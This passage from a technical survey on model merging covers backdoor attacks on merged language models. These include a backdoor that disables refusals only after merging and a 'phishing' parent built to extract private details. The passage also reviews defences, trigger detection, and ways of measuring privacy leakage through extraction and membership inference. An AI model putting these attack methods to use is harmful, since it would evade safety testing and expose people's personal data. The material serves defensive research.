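| DARE | 94.6% | 94.2% | 94.0% |
| DELLA | 95.4% | 96.8% | 96.2% |

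Ordinary performance hardly changed. With plain addition, accuracy on paraphrases was 74.4%, compared with 77.8% for a merge of clean models. Accuracy on the other two tasks differed by no more than one percentage point. With 500 inputs, the gap on paraphrases could be due to chance.

Older attacks did much worse under the same conditions. BadNets, one of the earliest backdoor attacks, had an ASR of 100% in the parent and 0% in every Llama merge. BadMerging scored 0% before and after merging, probably because its developers built it for image encoders. Testers therefore can't assume that results for image models apply to language models.

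Dilution reduced the ASR of Merge Hijacking only when the attacker's model made up very little of the merge. The ASR was already high when that model's share was 0.2, which is less than it would have in an equal three-way merge. Adding more clean parents did not lower the ASR, which stayed at 100% as the number of merged tasks rose from two to six. Changing only the kind of trigger had a larger effect, giving ASRs from about 53% to 100%, so each figure applies to a particular trigger as well as a particular merge.

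Yuan and colleagues also merged their model with publicly available mathematics models and reported that the attack still worked. Their main experiments show that a trigger can reliably control a merged model's output, but making a model print an unrelated word is very different from making it give harmful help.

Chen and colleagues tested that harder outcome by adapting the attack to overcome refusals and using further fine-tuning to make the backdoor less visible in the parent. In 18 merges of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, the adapted attack's ASR never exceeded 46.7%, and it was 0% in all six Qwen merges. The adapted parents had ASRs of only 48.3%, 35.0% and 2.5% before merging, so the adaptation caused much of the weakness. The result is therefore not a failed replication, but it suggests that the original rates of over 90% may not carry over to other outcomes.

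### A backdoor that appears only after merging

In Chen and colleagues' own attack, the attacker supplies only one parent model, which refuses harmful requests with or without the trigger. The backdoor becomes active when somebody merges that parent with ordinary models. In Wang and colleagues' earlier paper, *From Purity to Peril*, the attacker had to control all the parents to get this effect.

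For each of three base models, the researchers made six merges, using three methods and either one or two additional parents. The table shows the percentage of the 120 requests that the models answered without refusing.

| Starting model | Attacker's parent, with trigger | Control merges, with trigger | Suspect merges, without trigger | Suspect merges, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 3.3–6.7% | 8.3–17.5% | 90.8–94.2% |
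| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 0–3.3% | 2.5–4.2% | 85.8–89.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93.3–95.8% |

In their explanation, there is a region of possible weight settings where the model refuses triggered requests. The attacker's parent model lies just inside the edge of that region, and merging moves the weights outside it. A merge that weakens an ordinary backdoor can therefore activate this kind. A tester who knew the trigger but tried it only on the parent would miss the backdoor.

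These rates may somewhat overestimate the attack's success on new requests. The 120 test requests and the requests used to train the attacker's model both come from AdvBench, which contains near-duplicates, so some test requests probably resemble training ones. The keyword check may also have counted some unhelpful responses as successes. But neither problem could plausibly explain why the same merge refused every request until the trigger was added.

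### Cleaning a backdoored model by merging it

If merging dilutes backdoors, it might also serve as a defence. Arora, He and colleagues (*Here's a Free Lunch*, 2024) proposed averaging a backdoored model with other models trained for the same task. The other models may also have backdoors, as long as their triggers differ. They tested this mainly on BERT, a small language model used for classification, by merging one benign model with five that had each been backdoored by a different attack.

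They also tried the triggers on a benign model, and the results show why an ASR needs a control. The first three columns of figures are averages over the five attacks. The last is calculated from them and shows how much of the gap between the backdoored and benign models the merge closed.

| Task | Backdoored models | After merging | Benign model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 95.0% | 23.1% | 18.4% | 94% |
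| Offensive posts | 96.8% | 50.5% | 42.4% | 85% |
| News topics | 91.0% | 2.8% | 2.1% | 99% |
| Questions and answers | 98.9% | 26.5% | 15.4% | 87% |

The merged model's ASR of 50.5% on offensive posts makes the defence look less effective than it was. The benign model gave the attacker's label to 42.4% of the same inputs, presumably because it often mistakes offensive posts for harmless ones even without an attack, so the backdoors that survived the merge added only about eight points. On questions and answers, the final ASR was much lower, but the backdoors added more, about 11 points.

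Merging more models lowered the ASR further, as expected if merging dilutes each backdoor. When Arora and colleagues averaged a single backdoored film-review model with the benign one, the ASR was between 34.7% and 66.1%, depending on the attack. When they averaged all six models, it was between 3.9% and 47.5%. Leaving out the benign model made little difference. These results seem to conflict with Pawlak and colleagues' finding that backdoors can reinforce one another, but differences in the triggers may explain this. Arora and colleagues' five attacks on BERT used very different triggers, while the strongest reinforcement in Pawlak and colleagues' image models was between backdoors with similar triggers.

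The defence hardly reduced accuracy. On film reviews, the merged model scored 92.9%, compared with an average of 92.4% for the backdoored models. However, the defence requires several models that share a base model and a task, and these may not exist for an unusual task. DAN, a defence that filters out suspicious inputs, achieved a lower average ASR than merging on offensive posts (27.2%) and on questions and answers (3.2%), so Arora and colleagues' claim that merging consistently outperformed recent alternatives is too strong. Unlike merging, DAN needs a set of clean examples.

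*BadJudge* (2025) applies the same idea to language models that grade other models' answers. It also attributes the benefit to dilution, and recommends equal coefficients when both parent models have backdoors.

These results do not show that merging removes backdoors in general. The attacks on BERT were not designed to survive a merge. Merge Hijacking was, and it kept an ASR of 100% when the merge included six tasks. Chen and colleagues' attack works only if the model is merged. Merging is therefore a reasonable way to repair a model after an ordinary attack, such as when someone has unknowingly trained on poisoned data, but a poor defence against a supplier who expects the model to be merged.

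### What other defences achieve, and what they cost

Defences differ greatly in how much they reduce the ASR and how much they harm ordinary performance. The results below come from different attacks and models, so they show the size of each trade-off but can't be used to rank the defences.

| Defence | Tested on | ASR before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | Llama 3, hate speech | 100% → 45.0% | 84.6% → 82.8% |
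| CleanGen, fixed word as target | Llama 3, hate speech | 100% → 0% | 84.8% → 56.8% |
| CleanGen, wrong label as target | Llama 3, hate speech | 95.8% → 71.4% | 84.2% → 61.0% |
| Fine-pruning | Llama 3, hate speech | 100% → 100% | 84.6% → 85.4% |
| Defense-Aware Merging | Image models | 70.8% → 64.5% | 85.9% → 85.2% |
| Injection BV Subtraction | Image models | 98.4% → 64.2% | 63.6% → 42.9% |
| Linear Feature Path Minimization | Image models | 98.4% → 0.5% | 63.6% → 58.7% |

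Yuan and colleagues tested the first three defences against Merge Hijacking. Paraphrasing has another language model reword each input, which may remove the trigger. It reduces accuracy only slightly but adds a call to a second model for every request. CleanGen compares the merged model's output with that of a reference model during generation and replaces suspicious parts. It blocked the fixed word completely, but replaced so much else that accuracy at detecting hate speech fell by 28 points. CleanGen missed most of the attacks that aimed to produce a wrong label, which looks like a normal answer. Fine-pruning, which removes some weights and trains the model a little more, had no effect on the ASR.

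#### Defense-Aware Merging

Defense-Aware Merging (DAM) tries to remove backdoors during the merge. It looks for entries in the task vectors that either cause conflicts between tasks or react strongly to artificial disturbances that imitate a trigger, and resets them to the base model's values. It needs unlabelled examples from each task but no knowledge of the real trigger.

Yang and colleagues report that DAM reduces the ASR by 2 to 10 percentage points and lowers accuracy by only about 1%. The figures in the table come from a merge in which two of the six parents were backdoored, and the "before" figures are for the strongest ordinary merging method in the comparison. DAM lowered the ASR on the two affected tasks from 70.8% to 64.5%, but clean models scored 33.2% with the same triggers, so roughly five-sixths of the excess over clean models remained. On satellite images, one of the two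 tasks, the ASR was still 85.6%. DAM did better with four backdoored parents, lowering the ASR on the affected tasks from 44.5% to 34.0%.

The choice of ordinary merging method affected the attack success rate (ASR) more than the defence did. With two backdoored parents, simple averaging gave an ASR of 93.1% on the affected tasks, over 20 points higher than with the method that DAM improved on. Fisher merging gave an ASR of 59.6%, lower than DAM's, but its average accuracy over all six tasks was only 76.3%.

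#### Subtracting or suppressing the backdoor

Pawlak and colleagues' defence, Injection BV Subtraction, relies on the similarity between backdoor vectors. The defender creates a backdoor vector for a simple known trigger and subtracts it from the merged model, hoping to weaken an unknown attack as well. Pawlak and colleagues describe the defence as lightweight and general. However, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later found in *From Parameters to Feature Space* that it reduced the ASR of BadMerging only from 98.4% to 64.2% and lowered accuracy by about 21 points. Against LoBAM, it reduced the ASR from 86.1% to 8.6% but lowered accuracy by about 20 points.

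Zhu and colleagues' own defence, Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM), trains an additional task vector to counteract possible backdoors and adds it to the merge. The training requires a separate set of images, 10,000 in the experiments. Against BadMerging, LFPM almost eliminated the backdoor but lowered average accuracy by about five points. The loss varied widely between tasks, with accuracy unchanged on everyday objects but falling from 43.1% to 33.3% on traffic signs. Against LoBAM, LFPM left an ASR of 3.8%, and two existing defences did about as well.

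The researchers also measured the ASR at every strength of the defence, from no intervention to full replacement of the merged model, and calculated the area under the resulting curve, which they call Path-ASR. This avoids reporting only the setting where a defence looks best, and the same approach would suit merging coefficients.

#### Attackers who know about the defence

A defence that stops existing attacks may fail once attackers know how it works. Zhu and colleagues tested this on their own defence, LFPM, by designing an attack to defeat its two main steps. With LFPM, the attack's ASR fell from 99.96% to 2.4%, and accuracy fell from 62.7% to 57.1%. This is the strongest evidence for any defence in the table, though a determined outsider might find a better attack.

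DAM has not been shown to withstand an attack designed to evade it. Yang and colleagues tested it against BadMerging and found that the average ASR over all six tasks rose only from 35.8% to 36.4%, but BadMerging came before DAM, so its developers could not have designed it to evade DAM. Knowing the defence could help an attacker considerably. Against CleanGen, just changing the attacker's target from a fixed word to a wrong label raised the ASR from 0% to 71.4%.

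The results above for DAM, Injection BV Subtraction and LFPM are for image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. A language model can write almost anything, and there are no comparable figures on whether these defences would stop a trigger that turns off its refusals.

### When nobody knows the trigger

All these studies measure the ASR with a trigger that the researchers chose and that someone downloading a parent model would not know. The ASR therefore measures a known attack and can't show that a model has no backdoor.

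If a tester adds one trigger to 500 inputs and the attack never succeeds, the true ASR for that trigger is below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence, but the ASR for other triggers is still unknown. Trying every possible trigger is impractical. If a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 units of text, a tester running a thousand tests a second could try every single unit in under two minutes and every ordered pair in about four months, but every sequence of three would take more than 30,000 years. Some triggers aren't particular words, and one of the attacks that Arora and colleagues tested uses a sentence structure instead.

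#### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspicious outcome to an input that would cause it. According to Chen and colleagues, existing methods mostly look for fixed outcomes, such as one label or one piece of text. These methods are much less suited to a backdoor that turns off refusals, because harmful answers to different requests have little wording in common.

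A search can also find triggers that nobody planted. Pawlak and colleagues discuss these inherent triggers, which exploit weaknesses already present in the base model, so a clean merge may react to them too. A tester who finds a possible trigger should therefore measure its effect on new inputs, because the search favours patterns that happened to work on the inputs it used, and then try it on a control merge. If the trigger works equally well on the suspect and control merges, it probably exploits a weakness in the base model or in another parent. If it works only on the suspect merge, the tester has strong evidence of a backdoor and can calculate an ASR with all three comparisons.

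*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* argues that the weights of a fine-tuned model can also reveal its trigger. Someone who merges models could look for signs of a trigger in each parent's weights before the merge mixes them with other changes.

#### Detecting triggered inputs

Other detectors examine inputs while the model is in use. BEAT joins each incoming request to a known harmful request and measures how much this changes the model's output. A trigger that turns off refusals should cause a large change. Chen and colleagues tested BEAT on 100 triggered and 100 ordinary harmful requests. They reported the AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen triggered request higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

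| Starting model | Attacker's parent | Merged model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.2% | 94.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 57.4% | 96.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 51.1% | 100% |

BEAT could not detect the trigger in the parent model, where it had no visible effect, but detected it well in the merged model. This is encouraging because BEAT works without advance knowledge of the trigger. However, it can only detect a trigger that appears in a request, so running it on thousands of ordinary requests before release would not show that the model has no backdoor.

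A detector with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms. Suppose it catches 90% of triggered requests and wrongly flags 2% of the others, and one request in 10,000 contains a trigger. Out of a million requests, it would catch 90 of the 100 triggered ones and flag about 20,000 that contain no trigger. A service could send flagged requests to a separate safety check, but could not treat each flag as proof of an attack.

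## How is privacy leakage measured?

The two ways of measuring privacy leakage, PII extraction and membership inference, both test for signs of memorisation. A model has memorised a text if it gives that exact text a much higher probability than a similar model that was not trained on it.

Memorisation differs from ordinary learning. A model learns that Paris is the capital of France from thousands of documents, and would still learn it if any one of them were left out. But if a model can correctly complete "Maria Keller's phone number is", it has probably memorised a single record or a few copies of it.

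In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on court cases, Enron emails and reviews of healthcare providers. Personal details that occurred twice as often in the training data leaked about twice as often, but details that occurred only once could leak too.

One common test of memorisation gives the model the first 50 tokens of a training text (tokens are the units into which a model divides text) and checks whether it produces the next 50. One failed attempt is weak evidence that the model hasn't memorised the text, because a later attempt may succeed, just as repeating a harmful request may eventually produce a harmful response. To have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, an attacker needs about 230 attempts if each has a 1% chance of success, and about 230,000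 if each has a 0.001% chance.

### Three threats to personal details

Lukas and colleagues define three threats, which differ in what the attacker knows. In extraction, the attacker knows nothing about the individual training texts. To measure this, the tester has the model generate a large amount of text from an empty prompt (about four million tokens in their experiments) and uses a tagger, a program that finds names and other personal details, to compare the output with the training data. Many researchers use "PII extraction" for any recovery of a personal detail, so this narrower threat is called uninformed extraction below.

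In reconstruction, the attacker has a sentence from the training data with one detail missing, such as a hospital patient's name. Lukas and colleagues had the model suggest 64 possibilities, put each one into the gap, and kept the one that made the whole sentence most probable. On court cases, this attack, which used the words on both sides of the gap, found 18.3% of the missing names, compared with 5.8% for an older attack that used only the words before it.

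In an inference attack, the attacker also has a list of candidates that includes the right answer. A reported result has to include the length of the list, because a random guess is right 1% of the time with 100 candidates and 0.2% of the time with 500.

The table gives the results for GPT-2 Large on court cases. The last column is for a model trained with differential privacy, which limits the influence of each record.

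| Threat | What the tester supplies | What counts as success | Ordinary training | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed extraction | An empty prompt | A detail from the training data appears in the output | 23% of details | 3% |
| Reconstruction | A sentence with one detail missing | The attacker's best guess is correct | 18% of sentences | Under 1% |
| Inference | The same sentence and 100 candidates | The attacker picks the right candidate | 70% of sentences | 8% |

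The 70% applies only to someone who already has the rest of the sentence and a list of 100 names, so it does not mean that a stranger could learn 70% of the names. The attacker's prior knowledge also matters in studies of merging. Guo and colleagues describe their attack on merged models as data extraction, but their attacker has the text around the missing detail, so it is reconstruction by Lukas and colleagues' definition.

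### What counts as a match

Uninformed extraction is measured by recall, the share of the personal details in the training data that the attacker recovers, and precision, the share of the details the attacker extracts that are in the training data. Suppose the data contain 1,000 email addresses, and the model produces 400 different addresses, 100 of which are in the data. Recall is 10% and precision is 25%. More people are exposed when recall is higher, and an attacker can trust each result more when precision is higher. The two often move in opposite directions. As Lukas and colleagues generated more text from the model in the table, recall rose to 23% but precision fell from 50% to 30%.

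The tester also has to decide how closely the output must match the real text. Exact match accepts only a perfect copy. Partial match gives credit for similarity, often using ROUGE-L, a measure designed for scoring summaries. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, even if other words come in between. Recall is the length of this series divided by the number of words in the real text, and precision is its length divided by the number of words in the output.

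Suppose the model gets one digit of a phone number wrong and misspells the domain of an email address:

| Real detail | Model's output | Exact match | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 020 7946 0142 | 020 7946 0143 | 0 | 2 of 3, or 0.67 |
| maria.keller@example.com | maria.keller@exampel.com | 0 | 3 of 4, or 0.75 |

The ROUGE-L scores are similar even though the harm differs. Anyone who knows where Maria Keller works can correct the email domain at once, but an attacker who has the phone number doesn't know which digit is wrong and would have to choose among 99 numbers that differ from it in one digit. The scores also depend on how the program splits the text. The table's scores apply when it splits at spaces and punctuation. If it splits only at spaces, the email address is a single word and scores 0.

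Partial matching can give a high score to an answer that reveals nothing private. If the real sentence is "Maria Keller was admitted to hospital on 23 May" and the model writes "Anna Smith was admitted to hospital on 23 May", seven of the nine words match. Exact match on the personal detail is therefore safer as the main measure. Partial matches help find near misses that a person should check.

Even exact matching misses leaks that the tagger does not recognise. Lukas and colleagues used the same tagger to remove personal details from some training data and then to look for leaks. Models trained on the cleaned data leaked almost nothing by this measure, but any detail the tagger missed could have stayed in the data and leaked without being counted.

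### Membership inference

Membership inference tests only whether a text was in the training data. Revealing this can be harmful by itself, for example if all the training texts came from patients at one clinic.

The test gives each text a score. The simplest score is the loss, which is usually lower for texts from the training data. The tester chooses a threshold and classifies the texts on one side of it as members of the training data. The true positive rate is the share of members that the test identifies, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. The AUC, called the AUROC in the discussion of backdoor detectors, combines these two rates across all thresholds. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

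Serious leakage can occur even when the AUC is near 0.5. Suppose a test on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members uses a strict threshold that correctly flags 50 members and wrongly flags one non-member. If the test can't distinguish the other 950 members from non-members, its AUC is only about 0.52. Yet 50 of the 51 flagged texts were in the training data, so an attacker could be almost certain about those 50 people.

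Researchers therefore also report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 1% or 0.1%. Estimating such a low false positive rate accurately requires many non-members (examples that weren't in the training data). With 1,000 non-members, one false alarm gives an observed rate of 0.1%, but the true rate could be above 0.5%.

### Do membership tests work on language models?

The early results were mostly negative. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested existing attacks on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. In most settings the attacks barely beat random guessing. The researchers attributed this to the size of the dataset, which the models had seen only a few times, and to the fuzzy boundary between members and non-members.

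Other researchers had reported AUCs of about 0.8, but many had used older texts as members and texts written after the model's training as non-members. A program can often separate such texts by date without using the model. *SoK* (2024), a review of these attacks, did this with a classifier based only on which words each text contained, and the most useful words were mainly years. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), a similar classifier had an AUC of 0.753 on scientific papers split by date, compared with 0.745 for a published attack.

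However, an attack may still have detected leakage when its AUC is close to that of a baseline that ignores the model. In one comparison in *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024), such a baseline had an AUC of 0.79 on code from GitHub and the loss attack had 0.81, but their reported true positive rates were 0% and 37.2%, respectively.

#### Stronger attacks

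*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem with dates by choosing members and non-members at random from the same collection of web text. It used the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which compares a model's loss on a text with the losses of reference models, some trained on that text and some not. The study used more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters each.

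When models saw each text once, in a dataset of the usual size for the model, the attack's AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70. Repetition made the attack more successful. Over ten passes through the same data, the AUC for a model with 140 million parameters rose from 0.57 to 0.80.

Hayes and colleagues also checked whether the texts that LiRA identified could be extracted. Of the 1,000 texts it ranked as most likely to be members, 713 were. Even the easiest of these would have taken about 230,000 attempts to extract with 90% confidence. By contrast, in the models that Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned, sentences that were easy to identify as members usually also had details that were easy to reconstruct. A tester can't assume that either result holds for a merged model, so they should measure both membership and recovery of details.

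Fine-tuned models are much easier targets. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, developed an attack that needs only the fine-tuned model and its base model. It looks at the places in a text where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong, and measures how fine-tuning changed the log probability of the correct token:

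score = total of the increases / total of the decreases

If the changes at four such places are +0.6, +0.3, +0.1 and −0.1, the score is 1.0 / 0.1 = 10, which suggests a member. Changes of +0.2, +0.1, −0.3 and −0.2 give a score of 0.6.

Ilić and colleagues tested the attack on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members from the same dataset. On a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, the attack had an AUC of 0.98. It found 66.3% of members at a false positive rate of 1% and 14.0% at 0.1%, compared with 17.5% and 1.8% for the best earlier attack.

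The attack's success depended heavily on the type of fine-tuning. On news articles, at a 1% false positive rate, the attack found 82.6% of members when the researchers had fine-tuned all of GPT-2's weights, but only 1.5% when they had used LoRA. For Llama 2, a larger model, the figures were 99.0% and 17.6%. A report on a merge should therefore state how the private parent was fine-tuned.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because membership inference is weak against models that have seen each text once among millions of others but can be very strong against models fine-tuned several times on a small dataset. Most parents of merged models are fine-tuned this way. Merging may not protect them from Ilić and colleagues' attack, because halving every change in log probability would not change the attack's score. Another parent's changes could still obscure the signal, so the merged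 model itself needs testing.

#### The case for caution

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) concludes that researchers have overstated LiRA's effectiveness. Its advantage mostly disappeared when developers used standard measures against overfitting, which is when a model fits its training examples too closely. Repeated runs also flagged different records at very low false positive rates, although LiRA's ranking of records remained informative.

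The paper also found that precision fell when members made up a realistic share of the candidates, for the same reason that backdoor detectors raise many false alarms when triggers are rare. If only one candidate in 100 were a member, instead of half as in the example above, two-thirds of the texts the test flagged would be non-members. Low precision makes the attack less useful for searching a large population, but it does little to protect someone the attacker already suspects of being in the data.

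The best way to get a valid test set for a merge is to set aside a random part of the private data before fine-tuning the private parent on the rest. The tester can then train a classifier to tell the set-aside texts from the fine-tuning texts by their words alone. If its AUC is well above 0.5 on texts it was not trained on, the two groups differ in some way unrelated to the model, and the test set needs replacing.

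### Planted test records

A canary is an invented record that a tester adds to the training data, such as "The access code for Maria Keller is 493817", with the digits chosen at random. Nobody can guess the code from general knowledge. The tester can also create any number of similar codes that were never added, and so knows for certain which records were in the training data. Lukas and colleagues cite several earlier studies that used canaries.

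After training, the tester ranks all the possible codes by the probability the model gives them. The result is often expressed as exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the planted code)

If the planted code ranks first among the million possible six-digit codes, its exposure is about 20, and if it ranks 500,000th, its exposure is 1. A code that was never in the data would rank first only one time in a million. Exposure can therefore reveal memorisation too weak for the model to write the code out. The tester can also plant some codes once and others ten times to see how repetition affects leakage.

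Canaries don't show how many real details would leak, because random digits may be easier or harder to memorise than real customer records. They also have to be in the data before training, so someone who downloads a trained parent model can't use them to test it. A company that fine-tunes its own private parent can use them, preferably in a test copy that it does not release.

### What differential privacy guarantees

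A failed attack shows only that one attack failed. Differential privacy instead limits how much any single record can affect the result of training. A training method has this property, with parameters ε and δ, if the following holds for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set of possible outcomes:

probability with one dataset ≤ e^ε × (probability with the other dataset) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The small number δ allows for rare exceptions and is often set to one divided by the number of training records. Developers usually achieve the guarantee by limiting each example's effect on each training step and adding random noise.

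The formula also limits membership inference. Leaving δ aside, a test with a false positive rate of 0.1% can identify at most about 0.27% of members if ε is 1, and 5.5% if ε is 4. If ε is 8, e^ε is almost 3,000 and the limit is practically useless.

The guarantee covers every record and every attack, including attacks not yet invented. An empirical test covers only the records and attacks tried, but it can show how much leaks in practice, which may be far less than the guarantee allows. In Lukas and colleagues' experiments with an ε of 8, membership inference had an AUC of about 0.5, no better than guessing. A test can also expose a mistake in the developer's implementation if canaries leak more than the formula permits.

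Differential privacy protects individual records, but a fact about one person may appear in many of them. If ten colleagues mention Jane Doe's cancer diagnosis in their emails, removing one email hides very little. The simplest calculation for ten records multiplies ε by ten. This may help explain why Lukas and colleagues' attacker still picked the right name from 100 candidates 8% of the time, about eight times as often as by guessing. A tester relying on the membership AUC would have missed this leakage.

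### What happens to the guarantee in a merge

A computation on a differentially private model can't weaken its privacy guarantee unless it uses the private data again, and merging doesn't. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) show in *When Privacy Hurts Mergeability* that if each record went into only one parent, the merged model has the weakest of the parents' guarantees. If the parents have an ε of 2 and 8, the guarantee that covers everybody is 8. If one parent had no privacy protection, the people in its data have no guarantee, whatever guarantee the other parent has.

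In *Differentially Private Model Merging*, Yin, Zaheer and Li (2026) studied weighted averages of parent models trained on the same records. They proved that if the person merging them knows only the parents' privacy parameters, the guarantee for the average is no better than for publishing all the parents together. In the simplest calculation, the parents' ε values are added, so parents with an ε of 2 and 4 give a merge with an ε of 6.

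Averaging two models' outputs does not always hide the individual outputs. Suppose one model's output is always an even number and the other's is always a fraction below 1. If the average is 3.2, the sum is 6.4, so the outputs were 6 and 0.4. Yin and colleagues show that a better privacy guarantee is possible when whoever merges the models knows that the parents came from independent training runs and knows the details of the noise, because the noise in each parent then helps to protect the other. Their experiments used image classifiers, not language models.

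Whoever merges the models therefore needs to know whether the parents' private datasets overlap. Choosing the merging coefficients by testing on private data also breaks the rule against reusing the data, and would need its own privacy accounting. The guarantee usually covers only the fine-tuning data, not whatever the base model memorised earlier.

The protection can make models harder to merge. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a language model used for classification, on eight tasks with an ε of 4. The separate models averaged 80.6, and ordinary merges of them scored between 71.6 and 74.7. Some of this loss is normal in merging, but the researchers argue that the noise adds to it by making each model more sensitive to changes in its weights and moving it further from the base model. Their training method, which counteracts both effects, raised the scores to between 73.9 and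 77.0. These scores measure accuracy, and the evidence that the merged models are private comes from the proof.

### The four comparisons a merge needs

Suppose a company has fine-tuned a model on its staff's emails and wants to merge it with a mathematics model from an unknown supplier. A tester tries to recover the same 1,000 email addresses from each of four models, using the same prompts and number of attempts. The results in the table are invented.

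| Model | Addresses recovered | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Private parent alone | 12% | Leakage before merging |
| Control merge, with an ordinary mathematics model | 7% | Leakage after an ordinary merge |
| Suspect merge, with the unknown supplier's model | 15% | Leakage after the planned merge |
| Suspect merge, without the tested records in the private parent's training data | 4% | Correct guesses |

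In their main results, Guo and colleagues compare a private parent with a suspect merge, as in the first and third rows. Here, that comparison would show a rise of three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Merging with an ordinary mathematics model instead would have reduced leakage to 7%, as the control merge shows, so the suspect model is associated with an extra eight percentage points, far more than chance would explain.

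The fourth model shows how many addresses the merge can guess from people's names. It recovers 4%, so the private records account for 11 of the 15 points. The suspect parent may be better at guessing than an ordinary model, for example because its supplier trained it to write email addresses. The tester can check this by also making a version of the control merge without the records. If that version recovers 3%, the suspect parent's effect on the leakage of private records is (15 − 4) − (7 − 3) = 7 points.

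The tester should leave only the tested records out of training and keep the rest of the private data. If every address at the company has the form firstname.lastname, the model can learn this from some employees and apply it to the rest. Leaving out all the emails would also remove this pattern, so correct guesses based on it would look like memorised records. A good solution is to split the employees' records randomly in half, train one copy of the private parent on each half, and merge each copy separately. The tester can then compare how often each merged model recovers addresses from the half its private parent was trained on and from the other half.

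Retraining takes time, and only the owner of the private data can do it. Lukas and colleagues made a faster correction by excluding any detail that the model could already produce before fine-tuning. This removes famous names and details that are obvious from the prompt, but not guesses based on a pattern that the model learned during fine-tuning.

The tester can use the same four models for canary tests and membership inference. For membership inference, the tester should set each model's threshold separately so that all have the same false positive rate. Merging can shift the scores of both members and non-members, so a threshold chosen for the private parent could make the merged model appear to leak much more or much less than it does.

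## Does merging hide private training data or expose it?

Merging can do both. Averaging a model trained on private data with other models tends to weaken its memory of individual records, which makes them harder to recover with an ordinary query. But leakage can still rise if one of the other models answers questions that the private model would have refused, or if an attacker has prepared one of them for a particular query.

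### Why one parent's memories fade

Merging weakens a memorised record much as it weakens a backdoor, because the merging coefficient shrinks everything that only one parent model learned. If merging makes a wrong digit score highest at just one position in a phone number, the model gets the number wrong, even if most of it is still memorised.

However, if two parents were trained on the same record and are merged with coefficients of 0.5 each, their contributions add up to the full effect of fine-tuning. The merged model then retains the record about as well as either parent did.

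Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, tested this idea on GPT-2. They fine-tuned four copies on 3,000 passages of news text each, with 1,000 of the passages common to all four, and then averaged two, three or four of the copies. They measured memorisation with a ratio, averaged over the passages:

ratio = e^(loss of the tested model − loss of the base model)

If the base model has a loss of 3.1 per token on a passage and the fine-tuned model has a loss of 1.6, the ratio of the fine-tuned model's perplexity to the base model's is e^(−1.5), or about 0.22. A lower ratio means stronger memorisation, and a ratio of 1 means the model predicts the passage no better than the base model.

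| Models averaged | Passages only one parent was trained on | Passages every parent was trained on | New passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (no merge) | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1.50 |
| Two | 0.49 | 0.23 | 1.35 |
| Three | 0.66 | 0.24 | 1.30 |
| Four | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.28 |

The last column is each model's reported perplexity on a validation set divided by the base model's. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so this is the same kind of ratio.

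As the number of parents grew, the merged models memorised less of the unshared passages, but their memorisation of the shared ones hardly changed. Zaman and colleagues suggest that the owner of a private dataset could use this effect by splitting the data, fine-tuning a separate model on each part and merging the models. When they fine-tuned one model on all the passages together, its ratio was 0.35, so splitting and merging reduced memorisation. But that single model was better at predicting new text than the four-way merge. Splitting also protects only records that stay in one part, and an address that appears in fifty emails would probably end up in every part.

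The fading is also less complete than a ratio of 0.76 suggests. Fine-tuning had made these models worse than the base model at predicting news in general, so the memorised passages should be compared with new ones. The four-way merge has a ratio of 1.28 on new passages, and its ratio on the memorised passages is still about 41% lower. Membership tests depend on this gap. Zaman and colleagues explain that they did not count how many training passages such a test identifies because the count could not effectively distinguish a merged model from the models it was made from.

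Heavier training makes the problem clearer. In three-way merges, the ratios on unshared passages were almost the same whether the models had been trained for 5 passes through the data (0.68) or 20 (0.70). On new passages, the ratios were about 0.98 and 2.40. The ratio was therefore about 30% lower on memorised text than on new text for the lightly trained models, and 71% lower for the heavily trained ones. Without the comparison to new text, it would look as if merging had erased even heavy memorisation.

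An average over thousands of passages can't show how many records someone could extract. Maricato (2026) argues in *Leak It* that privacy audits should report extraction document by document instead of an aggregate membership score, because a small group of documents can leak word for word. The study did not involve merging, but it found that leakage of identifiers in ordinary prose rose from 4.0% to 12.1% as models grew from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, so results for GPT-2 may not hold for the larger models people merge today. Zaman and colleagues repeated their experiment only on BERT, another small model, and used only weighted averaging.

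### A parent prepared by an attacker

Guo and colleagues describe an attack called PhiMM, or "phishing model merging". The attacker trains a model to fill in missing personal details when given a particular instruction, then publishes it as a specialist in mathematics, medicine or programming. If someone merges it with a model trained on private data and puts the result on a website, the attacker can send it that instruction.

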